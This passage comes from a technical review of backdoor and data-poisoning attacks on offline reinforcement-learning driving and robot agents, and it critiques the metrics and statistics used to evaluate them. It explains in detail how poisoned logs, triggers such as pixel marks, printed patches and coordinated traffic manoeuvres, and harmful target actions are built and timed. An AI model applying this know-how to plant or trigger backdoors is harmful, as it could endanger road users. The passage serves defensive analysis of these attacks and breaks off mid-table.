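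Both percentages are correct, but the raw one depends on where the reward's designer chose to put zero. Another poisoned agent in the same experiment fell from 22 to −65, a raw loss of 395% and a normalised loss of 52.7%. The maximum cancels out of the normalisation formula, so the normalised loss is the fall in return divided by the distance from the normal score to the minimum. It therefore depends on how badly the deliberately bad agent scored. If that agent had scored −300, the CQL agent's normalised loss would have been 28.2%, with no change in how the CQL agent drove.

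Averages of these percentages can also mislead, because a small fall in return is a large percentage for an agent that starts near the minimum. Gong and colleagues report an average loss of 47.4% across nine algorithms in CARLA-Lane, but several of those algorithms barely learned to drive even without a trigger. Normalising the mean returns instead (167 without the trigger and 50 with it) gives a loss of 37.7%.

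Average displacement error (ADE) compares two paths. If $e_t$ is the straight-line distance between the tested car and the reference car at time step $t$, the ADE over $T$ steps is the mean of these distances:

$$\text{ADE}=\frac{e_1+e_2+\dots+e_T}{T}$$

Chen and colleagues use a clean agent's path as the reference, so their ADE measures how much the poisoning or trigger changes the drive. Mohan, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Real-Time Evaluation of Autonomous Systems under Adversarial Attacks*, instead compare predicted paths with the recorded path of their test car. They also report the final displacement error (FDE), which is the distance between the two paths at the last time step. An ADE of 2 metres means something different for each reference, because the clean agent may itself drive badly.

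A large ADE does not necessarily mean danger. If a reference car travels at 20 metres per second for ten seconds while the tested car stops almost at once on an empty road, the gap grows to 200 metres and the ADE is about 100, though nobody was at risk. Conversely, a car that drifts 1.5 metres into the path of a lorry has an ADE of at most 1.5 until it is hit. Chen and colleagues report an ADE of over 100 on their easy task. Much of this probably comes from the reference car driving on after the tested car has stopped, since a car that turns off a three-lane road can't get that far sideways before it stops.

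The mission violation rate (MVR) is closer to what a passenger would care about:

$$\text{MVR}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbb{1}(\text{the car does not reach its destination safely in episode } i)$$

A success rate treats all failures alike, whether the car stalls in an empty street or hits a pedestrian. Bench2Drive, a set of 220 short routes in the CARLA simulator, also uses a graded driving score, which Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) describe in *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* The score is the percentage of the route completed, multiplied by a penalty for each offence, such as 0.5 for hitting a pedestrian, 0.6 for hitting a vehicle and 0.7 for running a red light. A car that completes 80% of its route, hits one vehicle and runs one red light scores 80 × 0.6 × 0.7 = 33.6. Neither Gong and colleagues nor Chen and colleagues report such a score.

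The MVR also leaves open whether the car did what the attacker wanted. A car that was supposed to turn left but ran into the vehicle ahead counts as a violation all the same. For the false activation rate, an evaluator should therefore look for the target action itself, over $M$ episodes in which the traffic resembles the trigger without being the trigger:

$$\text{FAR}=\frac{1}{M}\sum_{j=1}^{M}\mathbb{1}(\text{the target action appears in episode } j)$$

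Chen and colleagues use the MVR in such traffic as a substitute. It includes ordinary crashes and misses a sudden left turn that the car happens to survive. The difference could be considerable on maps where even clean agents fail on a fifth of their trips. Running a clean agent in the same traffic would provide the missing baseline.

### Driving and comparing with a recording

Closed-loop testing, in which the agent's steering and throttle change what happens next, can produce all of these scores. In open-loop testing, the evaluator shows the agent recorded situations and compares its outputs with the recording, but those outputs don't affect what the agent sees next. Open-loop tests need few resources, are easy to repeat and can run on a real car. For example, Mohan and colleagues computed paths in a moving Audi without sending them to the controls.

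If an agent steers ten centimetres too far to the left at every step, an open-loop test records a ten-centimetre error each time, because every new situation starts from the recorded driver's position. In a closed loop, the errors add up until the car leaves its lane. *Post-Training in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) lists accumulating errors, interaction with other road users and recovery from mistakes as things that open-loop tests cannot measure. *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) points out that open-loop scores also often penalise valid alternatives. For example, if the recorded driver overtook a lorry, an agent that waits behind it gets a poor score even though waiting is safe.

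*Learning to Drive from a World Model* (2025) compares three steering policies for openpilot, an open-source driver-assistance system. The policy trained to imitate recordings had the lowest error on 1,500 held-out recordings, at 0.361, against 0.369 and 0.394 for the two policies trained in simulators. But in closed-loop tests in MetaDrive, it settled properly in its lane in only 5 of 24 scenarios and completed 8 of 20 lane changes. The other two passed all 24 lane tests and completed 20 and 19 of the lane changes.

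Comparisons across published systems also give little evidence that displacement error predicts closed-loop performance. For seven driving systems, Wang and colleagues report a rank correlation of −0.36 between displacement error and closed-loop driving score, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. The seven pairs of values they print give an even weaker correlation of −0.14. The system with the smallest error had the second-worst driving score. Open-loop scores that check for collisions, staying on the road and progress predicted closed-loop performance much better, with a correlation of 0.90 over eight systems. Even so, the system that ranked third on such a score came fifth in closed-loop driving, apparently because it drove too cautiously and lost points for slowness.

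Some evidence partly supports open-loop tests. In *DriveE2E* (2025), which uses more varied traffic than the usual recordings, the model with the largest displacement error also drove worst in closed-loop testing, but the model with the smallest error did not drive best.

Closed-loop scores depend on the simulator, the software that turns a planned path into steering, and the scoring rules. Wang et al. note that Hydra-NeXt scores 65.89 under one set of rules and 73.86 under another that treats slow driving separately and allows more time. For a backdoor, an open-loop test on recordings that contain the trigger could show that the agent would swerve left at that moment, but a closed-loop test is needed to show whether it then hits something or recovers. Gong et al. and Chen et al. both test in a closed loop, but only in simulators.

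### How many episodes, and how many agents?

Both groups average over 100 episodes, but an agent that never fails in 100 episodes could still have a failure rate of about 3%. If the true failure rate is $p$ and the episodes are independent, the chance of seeing no failure in 100 is $(1-p)^{100}$, which is still 5% when $p$ is 2.95%. At the same 5% threshold, it would take about 3,000 episodes without a failure to bring the upper bound on the failure rate down to one in a thousand.

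Differences between agents are also uncertain. On the medium MetaDrive task, Chen and colleagues' clean agent failed in 23% of episodes, while one poisoned agent failed in 15% when the trigger was absent. Poisoning is unlikely to have made the agent safer. Chen and colleagues give no error bars, but the 95% margin of error on a difference like this is about 11 percentage points, so chance could explain the 8-point gap.

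On the hard task the corresponding rates were 18% and 33%, a gap that chance variation between episodes would seldom produce. It could still have an innocent cause. Training starts from random network weights and takes the data in random order, so two agents trained by the same algorithm on the same log can drive differently. Many episodes of one agent measure that agent more precisely and say nothing about the next one. If $\sigma_{\text{run}}$ is the spread between training runs and $\sigma_{\text{ep}}$ the spread between episodes, the variance of an average over $K$ trained agents with $N$ episodes each is

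$$\frac{\sigma_{\text{run}}^2}{K}+\frac{\sigma_{\text{ep}}^2}{KN}$$

With only one trained agent ($K=1$), running more episodes doesn't shrink the first term. Suppose failure rates have a standard deviation of 8 points between training runs, and testing an agent for 100 episodes adds a sampling error of 4 points. Testing one agent for 1,000 episodes then gives a standard error of 8.1 points. Testing five agents for 100 episodes each gives a standard error of 4.0 points, with half as much driving but five times as much training.

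Gong and colleagues say they ran 100 episodes to account for randomness in the environment, which is only the second term. Their results probably include an example of the first, variation between training runs. On a hopping robot, one algorithm performed about 35% worse after poisoning even without the trigger, and they suggest that the algorithm's well-known instability may be the reason. Without repeated training runs, it is impossible to tell whether instability or the poisoning caused the drop.

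### Scoring an agent from the log alone

A developer who has no good simulator, and doesn't want to try an unknown agent on the road, may turn to off-policy evaluation. This means estimating a policy's value from trips that another driver recorded. A standard method is importance sampling, which *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes as a correction for the mismatch between the two drivers. Each recorded trip gets a weight $w_i$, which is the probability that the new policy $\pi$ would have chosen the recorded actions divided by the probability that the behaviour policy $\pi_b$ chose them:

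$$\hat V=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}w_iR_i,\qquad w_i=\prod_t\frac{\pi(a_t\mid s_t)}{\pi_b(a_t\mid s_t)}$$

Suppose the recorded driver, when behind a slow lorry, braked 80 times out of 100 for a reward of 1 each time and changed lane the other 20 times for a reward of 2. The new policy would brake 40% of the time and change lane 60% of the time. Each braking record gets the weight 0.4/0.8 = 0.5 and each lane change gets 0.6/0.2 = 3. The estimate is (80 × 0.5 × 1 + 20 × 3 × 2)/100 = 1.6, which is the new policy's true average reward.

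The ratios multiply at each step of a trip, so ten steps with a ratio of 3 give a weight of 59,049, and a single recording can dominate the estimate. If the recorded driver never changed lane, the log contains no lane changes to reweight. Li, Bi and Ding (2026), in *Adaptive Probe Design for Auditing AI Agents*, explain that the value of actions missing from the log cannot be identified from it without further assumptions, however many trips the same driver adds. They measure the mismatch between the new policy and the log by summing $d(s,a)^2/q(s,a)$ over all pairs of state and action, where $d$ is how often the new policy would visit a pair and $q$ is how often the pair appears in the log. The sum is 1 for a perfect match. A manoeuvre that makes up 10% of the new policy's driving and 0.1% of the log adds 10 to the sum.

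The proposed remedy, a limited number of test trips aimed at the gaps, improved the estimates in two simulated tasks and in a driving study based on Waymo recordings. A backdoor is a different kind of gap, though, because the method looks for situations that the agent would often meet in normal use, and an attacker chooses a trigger that hardly ever occurs there.

Evaluating the agent on the same poisoned log that trained it is worse, because that log contains the trigger, followed by the target action and a falsely high reward. An estimate based on it would count the dangerous swerve as good driving.

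An attacker can also target the estimate directly. In *Data poisoning attacks on off-policy policy evaluation methods*, Lobo, Singh and colleagues (2022) calculate how strongly each record influences the estimated value, then slightly change the most influential recorded states. Their attacker knows the data, the policy and the estimation method, and could use the attack to get a bad policy approved or a good one rejected. They report errors of more than 340% in a simulated HIV treatment task and 100% in a toy task of driving a car uphill, after corrupting 3–5% of the states. The true share is uncertain because the table with these errors lists it as 1.0, while the paper elsewhere writes 5% as 0.05. Random changes had little effect.

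No estimator was safe in every task. Weighted importance sampling, which divides by the sum of the weights instead of by $N$, had an error of at most 0.1% in the HIV task and 100% in the hill task. A method that fits a value function had errors above 340% in the HIV task and below 0.1% in the hill task. Lobo and colleagues tested medical and simple control problems with linear models, so the size of the effect for driving logs is unknown. Evaluating the agent on a log from another source would force an attacker to poison two datasets. But if the second log is clean, it almost certainly lacks the backdoor's trigger, so the estimate covers only driving that the backdoor doesn't affect.

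## What happens when a fixed mark is the trigger?

The simplest trigger is a mark that looks the same every time, such as a white square in the corner of the camera image. BAFFLE, which Gong and colleagues posted in 2022 and published in 2024, started this line of work for offline reinforcement learning, and it is the baseline for most later attacks. Its attacker can alter and publish a dataset but has no access to the simulator or the training run and doesn't know which algorithm the developer will choose.

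### How BAFFLE alters the data

The attacker first has to find the most harmful action in each situation. Low-reward actions in the log are a poor guide, because the recordings usually come from a reasonable driver whose worst actions may be quite mild. Lowering the reward of good actions wherever the mark appears wouldn't do much either, because the agent would learn to avoid a good action without learning to prefer a dangerous one.

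BAFFLE therefore trains a second agent on the same log with the goal reversed, so that it looks for the policy with the lowest expected return:

$$\pi_w=\arg\min_{\pi}J(\pi)$$

In a lane-following task, an agent trained to minimise its return should learn to leave the lane as fast as possible. Training from a log suits this purpose well because the log already contains situations from later in a trip. An agent learning online would crash almost at once in every attempt, so it would never learn how to fail from those situations.

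The attacker then picks 10% of the recorded steps at random and changes each one from $(s,a,r)$ to

$$(s+\delta,\;a_w,\;r_h)$$

Here $\delta$ is the mark, $a_w$ is what the harmful agent would do in state $s$, and $r_h$ is a reward higher than 75% of those in the log. Suppose a record shows the car in a gentle left-hand bend, steering slightly left for an ordinary reward. After the change, the image contains a white square, the steering points hard right, and the reward is high. The attacker leaves the rest of the trip unchanged, so the next image still shows the car in its lane and the swerve appears harmless. A higher reward might make the attack more effective, but thousands of exceptional rewards in the log would look suspicious.

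Gong and colleagues also tried adding the false records to the log instead of replacing real ones. The agents' ordinary performance differed by only 0.9% on average, and an enlarged dataset is easier to notice, so they kept replacing records.

### The driving test

In CARLA-Lane, the mark is a white 4-by-4-pixel square in the top left corner of the 48-by-48 image. At a poisoning rate of 10%, the attacker alters about 10,000 recorded steps. Gong and colleagues trained agents with nine algorithms on the altered log and ran each for 100 test trips. In ordinary driving, the poisoning reduced the agents' performance by 0.7% on average.

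The mark either appeared for a single step at regular intervals or stayed for one unbroken stretch that began at a random moment. A trip lasts about 200 steps, so a mark on every tenth step and a mark that stays for 20 steps are visible for roughly the same total time. The mark on every tenth step lowered the normalised return by 20.1% on average, and the unbroken 20-step mark lowered it by 47.4%, probably because a car can correct one bad steering command at the next step, while twenty in a row carry it out of its lane. When the mark appeared on only one step in fifty, the average loss was 5.2%.

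The paper's abstract gives 47.4% as the result for driving, but this is an average over nine very unequal drivers:

| Algorithm | Return without the mark | Mark on every 10th step | Mark for 20 steps in a row | Loss for 20 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IQL | 420 | 386 | 379 | 7.3% |
| CQL | 419 | 290 | 216 | 36.1% |
| Behaviour cloning | 400 | 315 | 207 | 35.5% |
| BCQ | 221 | 160 | 23 | 54.4% |
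| TD3+BC | 49 | 21 | −18 | 34.9% |
| AWAC | 31 | 7 | −54 | 48.9% |
| BEAR | 22 | −49 | −65 | 52.7% |
| SAC, offline version | −16 | −33 | −135 | 93.7% |
| PLAS | −34 | −76 | −104 | 64.2% |

The last column is calculated from the returns, normalised as before. It differs from the published percentages for IQL (9.1%), TD3+BC (32.3%) and, very slightly, SAC (94.0%). For IQL, the published losses for shorter stretches don't match the returns either. The paper reports a 23.0% loss for a five-step mark, but the loss calculated from the returns is 3.2%.

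Five of the nine agents scored below 50 without the mark, so they could hardly drive. Poisoning doesn't explain these low scores, since it lowered each algorithm's ordinary performance by at most about 6% in this task. When the mark appeared, these five lost 58.9% on average and the other four lost 33.3%, so agents that already drove poorly account for much of the headline figure. Among the better four, BCQ scored only about half as much as the others.

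Gong and colleagues conclude from results like these that no existing offline algorithm is immune. The driving results are good evidence of this for behaviour cloning, BCQ and CQL, each of which lost more than a third of its performance. The five weak agents add little evidence, because a developer would reject them after the first test drive.

The IQL result is hard to interpret because its agent lost only 41 of 563 points, and the paper reports one agent per algorithm and no spread between trips. With the mark on every twentieth step, the agent lost 3.9%, compared with 1.3% for clean agents, so the backdoor can explain only a small loss. IQL is vulnerable elsewhere, losing between 59% and 80% on three simulated robots under the 20-step trigger. It may resist the attack in CARLA-Lane, or this one agent may never have learned to notice such a small square. Several more training runs would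 help distinguish these explanations.

Behaviour cloning ignores rewards but still lost 35.5%, so always pairing the white square with a harmful action was enough to compromise that algorithm. Further training on clean data barely weakened BAFFLE's backdoors, and common detectors missed most of the altered records.

### Choosing which records to alter

BAFFLE's reviewers objected that it picks records at random. Gong and colleagues replied that a pattern in the selection could reveal the attack, but conceded that a better selection might make it stronger. *CS-GBA*, from January 2026, alters the 5% of steps with the largest temporal-difference error, a measure Qiu and colleagues also use. Its attacker can read and edit the whole log but does not control training.

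To create the trigger, the attacker picks one number in the robot's state that normally rises and falls with others, sets it to a value that only 5% of the records exceed, and leaves the related numbers unchanged. A similar trigger for a car would be a high speed reading while the wheels barely turn. This is subtler than a white square because each number is plausible on its own and only the combination is odd.

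To choose the harmful action, the attacker starts from the recorded one and moves it a few small steps in the direction that lowers its estimated value:

$$\tilde a\leftarrow a-\eta\,\nabla_a Q(\tilde s,a)$$

Here $\tilde s$ is the state with the trigger and $\eta$ is the step size. Small steps keep the result close to the recorded actions, so CQL penalises it less.

On a simulated walking robot trained with CQL, an attack that altered 5% of the records cut the return from 3,430 to 452 when the trigger appeared on every tenth step. BAFFLE altered twice as many records and cut the return to 1,336. When the attacker chose the 5% at random, with everything else unchanged, the return was 2,972, so the choice of records clearly mattered here. But the advantage over BAFFLE depends on the trigger schedule. With a trigger on every twentieth step, the return was 3,166, against 3,234 under BAFFLE,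 so neither attack did much harm. On a hopping robot trained with BCQ, BAFFLE did slightly more damage with a 20-step trigger.

A bigger problem with the comparison is that BAFFLE performs very differently in the two papers. For a running robot trained with CQL, Gong and colleagues report that a 20-step trigger cut the return from 4,700 to 1,710. In *CS-GBA*, the same attack at the same poisoning rate cut it only from 4,695 to 4,576. The implementations must differ, and until someone finds out how, it is hard to say how much the newer attack improves on the older one. *CS-GBA* also includes no driving tests.

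*UBA-ORL* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) builds on BAFFLE with an attack that exploits data deletion requests. The attacker is an ordinary contributor who uploads two batches of recordings containing the same trigger. One batch pairs the trigger with harmful actions and the other with the original, harmless ones, and both carry high rewards. During training, the harmless batch largely masks the harmful one. The attacker then asks the company to delete the harmless batch, as privacy law might allow, and the company retrains its agent without it.

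On a hopping robot trained with TD3+BC, the return under a ten-step trigger fell from 3,473 to 2,703 after the deletion, while the return without the trigger stayed near 3,640. Deleting the same number of ordinary recordings had much less effect. Over six combinations of robot and algorithm, the loss caused by the trigger rose by an average of 23.4 percentage points. That average includes one doubtful case, a walking robot trained with BCQ. Its return under the trigger hardly changed, and the gap grew mainly because the retrained robot walked better without the trigger. The attack requires a company to delete one batch of a person's recordings and keep another. It was tested only on two simulated robots, neither of them a car.

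### Altering a trained model

*TrojanTO* (2025) covers attacks on Decision Transformers and two related sequence models. Its headline figure, 0.3% of trajectories, is the smallest of all, but its attacker has far more power than BAFFLE's. The attacker takes a trained model, trains it further and releases the altered version for others to download. The version of the paper accepted at ICLR 2026, a machine learning conference, describes this as a post-training attack. The 0.3% is the share of trajectories the attacker needs for the extra training, so altering 0.3% of a public log would not necessarily have the same effect.

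In each training round, the attacker makes two copies of a batch of recordings and leaves one unchanged so that the model keeps its normal skills. In the other, the attacker adds the trigger to a single step and trains the model to respond to it with the target action. For the first half of training, the attacker alternates between adjusting the model and adjusting the trigger, so that each adapts to the other.

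The test was stricter than BAFFLE's. An attack succeeded only if every component of the model's output came within a set distance of the target action at the triggered step, so a lower return was not enough. The six tasks were simulated robot and navigation tasks, and none involved driving. Averaged over these tasks and three kinds of model, the attack succeeded 71.9% of the time, compared with 36.9% for BAFFLE with 10% of the data. The altered models kept about 91% of their normal performance. Success rates on single tasks ranged from 30% for a Decision Transformer in a maze to 100% for the same model on a running robot.

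Some of the side experiments are more useful than the averages for judging other attacks. Changing the rewards made almost no difference, which fits the cloning result in CARLA-Lane, since a Decision Transformer also learns by reproducing recorded actions. Extreme actions were much easier to implant than moderate ones. On the walking robot, a target with every joint at its limit succeeded in at least 99% of attempts, while a target in the middle of the range succeeded in 11%. If cars are similar, full steering lock would be an easier target than a slight drift towards the kerb. Success also depended on where the trigger was placed. With the same target action on the running robot, placing it in one set of three state numbers gave a success rate of 91.5%, and placing it in another gave zero. An evaluator who tries one trigger and finds no effect has therefore learned little about other triggers.

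### Poisoning without false actions

Kalra et al. came closer to driving in November 2025, with a simple racing game. They trained the agent by behaviour cloning. It sees a 96-by-96-pixel image and chooses among five actions: accelerate, brake, turn left, turn right or do nothing. The attacker can edit the images in the log but does not change the actions.

The attacker paints a red square of 3 by 3 pixels onto some of the images in which the recorded driver was already accelerating. The recorded action is still correct for each altered image, so an inspector who compares actions with situations would find nothing wrong. But the agent learns to accelerate when it sees a red square. After training with the square on 5% of those images, or 2.31% of the dataset, the agent accelerated in 96% of cases when the square was present and 31% when it was absent. Its ordinary score was 839, compared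 with 841 for an agent trained on clean data. A patch of grey noise, which is harder to spot, controlled the agent in 80% of cases.

Making the agent accelerate doesn't always do harm. On a straight road it may have been about to accelerate anyway. When Kalra et al. showed the red square at 100 randomly chosen steps, the average score fell only from 833 to 795. They then chose the moments using the entropy of the agent's action probabilities, a measure of how undecided it is:

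$$\mathcal{H}(s)=-\sum_{a}\pi(a\mid s)\log\pi(a\mid s)$$

The attacker shows the square only when the entropy is below 0.005 and the agent is about to do something other than accelerate. An entropy that low means the agent is more than 99.9% certain of its action, which suggests that only one action is good, as in a sharp bend. With the same limit of 100 steps, the average score fell to −4,732. The results varied widely between runs (standard error 1,179), but the difference from random timing is far too large to be chance.

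This attacker needs to read the agent's action probabilities during the drive, which would be hard on a public road. An attacker who waited for a bend might do nearly as well, though Kalra et al. did not test that. BAFFLE's 20-step stretches began at random moments, so a well-timed mark could do more damage than the CARLA-Lane table shows.

### Printed patches and a real robot

All of these tests wrote the trigger directly into the agent's input. In *When Backdoors Meet Partial Observability*, Huang, Ye and colleagues (2026) printed the trigger as a patch and laid it on the floor in front of a TurtleBot3, a small wheeled robot. The robot had to use a camera and a laser scanner to reach a goal indoors without hitting anything. The attacker chose what the robot should do when it saw the patch: turn left, turn right, stop or drive straight on towards an obstacle.

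A fixed pattern is a poor trigger in this setting because the attacker controls only part of what the robot senses. The laser readings differ on every run, and the camera sees the patch from changing angles. Huang and colleagues therefore trained an image generator to produce many variants of the patch. During training, they varied the patches' size, perspective and brightness and sometimes covered part of them. They inserted the patches into the 5% of training steps that mattered most for the policy.

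With a patch present, the robot carried out the attacker's chosen behaviour in 83.5% of trials. Without one, it reached its goal in 89.1% of trials, compared with 91.1% for a clean robot. The attack succeeded in only 43.4% of trials when the robot was trained on a single fixed patch, and in 56.7% without the variations in size, angle and light. Three earlier attacks, developed mainly in simulation, succeeded in between 21.3% and 57.0% of trials.

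Huang and colleagues attribute the failure of fixed patches largely to the changing laser readings. Their experiment doesn't isolate that cause, because training with a range of patches also prepares the robot for changes in how any one patch looks. They describe an attacker who can only insert patches into a small part of the training data. But in their procedure the attacker also runs extra training updates that push the policy towards the target behaviour, which requires control of the training itself. The robot learned by trial and error in a simulator and was then tested in a real room. The experiment shows that a printed mark can set off a backdoor in a physical machine, but it doesn't involve offline learning or a road.

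### What a camera on the road would see

Gong and colleagues suggest that an attacker could activate the backdoor by putting a small sign on the road. Unlike a sign, the mark in their tests stays 4 pixels wide, pure white and in the same corner however the car moves.

A rough calculation shows how large the difference is. Suppose the camera has a field of view of 90 degrees and produces an image 48 pixels wide. A sign $W$ metres wide at a distance of $D$ metres then covers about

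$$24\,\frac{W}{D}\ \text{pixels}$$

A sign one metre wide is one pixel across at 24 metres and four pixels across at 6 metres. At 10 metres per second, the car covers the 18 metres between those points in 1.8 seconds, and the sign grows and moves across the image throughout. If the sign stands three metres to the left of the camera and three metres above it, it starts near the centre of the image and reaches the top left corner when the car is about 3.3 metres away. It passes through the area of BAFFLE's square in less than a tenth of a second. At ten steps a second, that is one step at most, and single-step marks did the least damage in CARLA-Lane.

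An image network might also react to a white square elsewhere in the picture, since such networks usually detect the same patterns across the whole image. That would make the attack easier to carry out, but a white van or a gap in the clouds would also be more likely to set it off by accident, and the developer might notice.

BAFFLE's robustness test does not answer these questions. Gong and colleagues changed the brightness of every pixel by a random amount of up to one eighth of the full range, and the average loss over the four tasks barely changed, from 31.0% to 30.4%. But they kept the square's position and size fixed, and random noise differs from dusk or low sun, which would darken or brighten the whole mark at once. The triggers in *TrojanTO* were more fragile on one robot, where errors of up to 10% in the trigger's values lowered the success rate from 98% to 78%.

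An attacker could keep the mark in one place by sticking something to the windscreen or the lens. This requires access to the particular car, and the mark would then be there on every trip, including any test drive. The attacker could instead write the square into the camera signal while the car is moving. But an attacker with that much access to the car's electronics may have more direct ways to make it crash, so the backdoor would add little.

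Triggers made of state values also raise the question of how an attacker would gain access. Wang and colleagues list false GPS signals, false laser returns and tampering with individual sensors as possible routes, but note that cars that compare several sensors would reject many impossible readings. They consider uploading poisoned recordings more practical. An upload can plant a backdoor, but in their tests the backdoor caused harm only when the trigger appeared again during operation.

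A painted mark would have no effect on some driving agents. The MetaDrive agent, for example, receives distances and no camera image, so an attacker has to move something on the road to change those distances without touching the car.

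## Can the movements of other cars be the trigger?

When a car overtakes on the left, some of the distances that the MetaDrive agent receives get shorter. If poisoned data has trained the agent to treat a certain manoeuvre as a trigger, a driver in the next lane can activate the backdoor without touching the agent's car. Chen and colleagues presented such an attack on offline reinforcement learning at NeurIPS in 2025. Several earlier attacks had used parts of the idea.

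### Earlier triggers made of behaviour

*BackdooRL* (2021) used an opponent's actions as the trigger in two-player games. According to *Don't Watch Me* (Yu and Liu, 2022), the attacker trained one policy to play well and another to lose quickly, then recorded games in which the player switched to the losing policy after the opponent made a certain sequence of moves. A network learned to imitate these recordings, which amounts to behaviour cloning on a poisoned log.

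*Stop-and-Go* (2022) attacked agents that control cars to reduce congestion. The trigger was a particular combination of speeds and positions among the cars on a circular track. When it occurred, the agent either braked and caused a jam or kept accelerating into the car in front, causing a crash that the attacker could use for an insurance claim.

Other attacks targeted trajectory prediction software, which forecasts the paths of nearby road users. *Manipulating Trajectory Prediction with Backdoors* (2023) describes an attacker who plants a strong correlation in the training data between a trigger and a false forecast. Standard accuracy measures did not reveal the backdoor, so the paper recommends inspecting datasets by hand. Pourkeshavarz, Sabokrou and Rasouli (2024), in *Adversarial Backdoor Attack by Naturalistic Data Poisoning on Trajectory Prediction in Autonomous Driving*, also planted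 a backdoor that produces wrong forecasts. A wrong forecast causes harm only if the planning software acts on it.

Yu and Liu's attack is the closest to the later one. Their agent drives in a simple traffic simulator, where it receives the positions, speeds and headings of up to six nearby cars, and its network has a memory of earlier steps. The trigger combines a logical formula about the position of the attacker's car with a list of driving commands for that car. In one example, the attacker starts 30 to 60 metres ahead in the lane to the right, moves into the agent's lane while accelerating to 25 metres per second, holds that speed for one step, then moves back to the right and slows to 20 metres per second.

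For a limited time after this manoeuvre, the attacker replaces the agent's reward with one that favours crashing. If $d$ is the gap to the car in front in metres, capped at 60, the false reward is

$$r^{a}=2.5\cdot\mathbb{1}(\text{crash})+0.4\cdot\frac{60-d}{60}$$

In Yu and Liu's attack, following at 15 metres earns the agent 0.3 points, and hitting the car in front earns 2.9. They report that the trigger led to a crash more than 98.5% of the time and that the backdoor changed ordinary performance by at most 3.1%. Their agent learns online, though, so the attacker has to control the training run and change rewards while the agent drives. The attack by Chen and colleagues needs only a log, and it coordinates several cars. In their abstract, they describe earlier work as mainly using pixel-level triggers, but that description leaves out much of this history.

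### Describing a manoeuvre in temporal logic

To generate many examples of "two cars pass at once", an attacker needs a test that a computer can apply. Such a test can be written in temporal logic, a formal language for statements about when something happens. Two of its basic operators are "eventually" and "always". "Eventually between seconds 3 and 6, the car is in this square" is true if the car is there at some moment in that period. If "always" replaces "eventually", the car must be there for the whole period.

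These statements can also have a score. Let $\mu(t)$ be a number that is positive when the condition holds at time $t$ and negative when it doesn't, with a size that measures the margin. The scores over a window from $a$ to $b$ are then

$$\rho(\text{eventually})=\max_{a\le t\le b}\mu(t),\qquad \rho(\text{always})=\min_{a\le t\le b}\mu(t)$$

Suppose the condition is that a car is inside a square one metre wide. A simple choice for $\mu$ is 0.5 minus the car's distance in metres from the centre of the square, where the distance is the larger of the lengthwise and sideways distances. If that distance is 6, 2, 0.2 and 3 metres at seconds 3, 4, 5 and 6, $\mu$ is −5.5, −1.5, 0.3 and −2.5. The "eventually" statement scores 0.3, so it is true, and the "always" statement scores −5.5, so it is false. A car whose closest distance was 2 metres would score −1.5 on "eventually". The score therefore distinguishes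 a near miss from a car that was nowhere close, even though the "eventually" statement is false for both.

Chen and colleagues write one "eventually" statement for each attacking car, requiring it to reach a particular one-unit-wide square within a particular time window. To describe two cars passing at once, they place the squares in the lanes on either side of the ego vehicle and use the same time window for both. The manoeuvre counts as the trigger only if every car's score is positive. This language specifies where a car must arrive but not how it gets there, so a car that brakes hard and one that coasts can get the same score. Chen and colleagues leave richer descriptions to future work.

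A program finds suitable manoeuvres by trial and error. The ego vehicle drives in the middle of three lanes, with the attackers in the outer two. Each attacker has a starting position from 0 to 50 along the road and a speed from 20 to 50 miles per hour, both whole numbers. That gives 1,581 settings for one attacker and about 2.5 million for two. The program simulates a setting, scores it, and saves it as a trigger if all the scores are positive or as a lookalike if they are all below −15. Otherwise, it changes the positions and speeds and tries again.

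### From manoeuvre to poisoned log

In the recordings of the trigger manoeuvre, the attackers replace the ego vehicle's actions with a target action, either a sudden left turn or sudden braking. Chen and colleagues set the false reward at half the largest final reward so that the agent would learn the connection between the manoeuvre and the target action without overfitting to it.

The log also includes traffic patterns that resemble the trigger but are not paired with the target action, so the agent learns to drive on normally when it encounters them. Chen and colleagues call this negative training.

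The poisoning rate is 10% in most experiments, and the log contains as many lookalikes as poisoned trajectories. If the 10% counts only the trajectories with the target action, the attacker supplies about a fifth of the log. Chen and colleagues also tried 20%, 30% and 40%, and found that higher rates made the trigger more reliable and ordinary driving worse. They tested no rate below 10%, whereas CS-GBA alters 5% of the steps in its log. An outside supplier is unlikely to provide a tenth of a large company's driving data, so a test at 1% would be more informative than one at 40%.

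### Results in MetaDrive

Chen and colleagues tested three manoeuvres. In one, two cars pass the ego vehicle at once, one on each side. In another, one car passes on one side while a second overtakes. In the most complicated one, a car ahead on the left brakes suddenly while another overtakes. The table shows mean returns for poisoned COptiDICE agents without and with the trigger, over 100 episodes each, when the target action was a left turn. The percentage in brackets is the mission violation rate (MVR) with the trigger.

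| Manoeuvre | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two cars pass at once | 368 → 8 (100%) | 310 → 43 (100%) | 268 → 82 (100%) |
| One passes, one overtakes | 360 → 15 (100%) | 300 → 38 (89%) | 255 → 46 (100%) |
| One brakes, one overtakes | 385 → 131 (90%) | 303 → 69 (73%) | 246 → 76 (56%) |

On the easy task, the clean agent's return is 388 and it never fails. The poisoned agent does almost as well in ordinary traffic, with a return of 368 and no failures. When two cars pass at once, its return drops to 8 and it fails every time. The agent gains about one point per metre and loses ten for leaving the road, so a return of 8 means the car typically got less than 20 metres before it ran off the road. The two cars must therefore pass it almost at the start of the trip.

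The braking manoeuvre was the hardest trigger to implant, which Chen and colleagues attribute to the more complex coordination between the cars. On the hard task, the agent failed in 56% of episodes with the manoeuvre, compared with 21% in ordinary traffic. Adding more attacking cars also weakened the effect at a given poisoning rate, so an attacker who wants an elaborate trigger has to poison more data.

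When the target action was sudden braking, the agents failed in 53% to 100% of episodes. These figures are harder to interpret because a car that stops without crashing has also failed to reach its destination. Chen and colleagues don't report how many of these episodes ended in a collision.

Two further tests imitated bad weather on the medium task. The fog test set 5% of the laser distances to zero, and the rain test lowered tyre friction from 0.9 to 0.5. When the trigger appeared, the poisoned COptiDICE agent failed in 89% of foggy episodes and 100% of rainy ones. Clean agents in ordinary traffic also drove worse, failing in 30% of foggy episodes and 40% of rainy ones.

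### Differences between algorithms

The attack was less reliable with the other four algorithms. BC-Safe is behaviour cloning trained only on trajectories with a low safety cost. The table gives the poisoned agents' MVR without and with the trigger.

| Algorithm | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour cloning | 33% → 90% | 45% → 71% | 35% → 31% |
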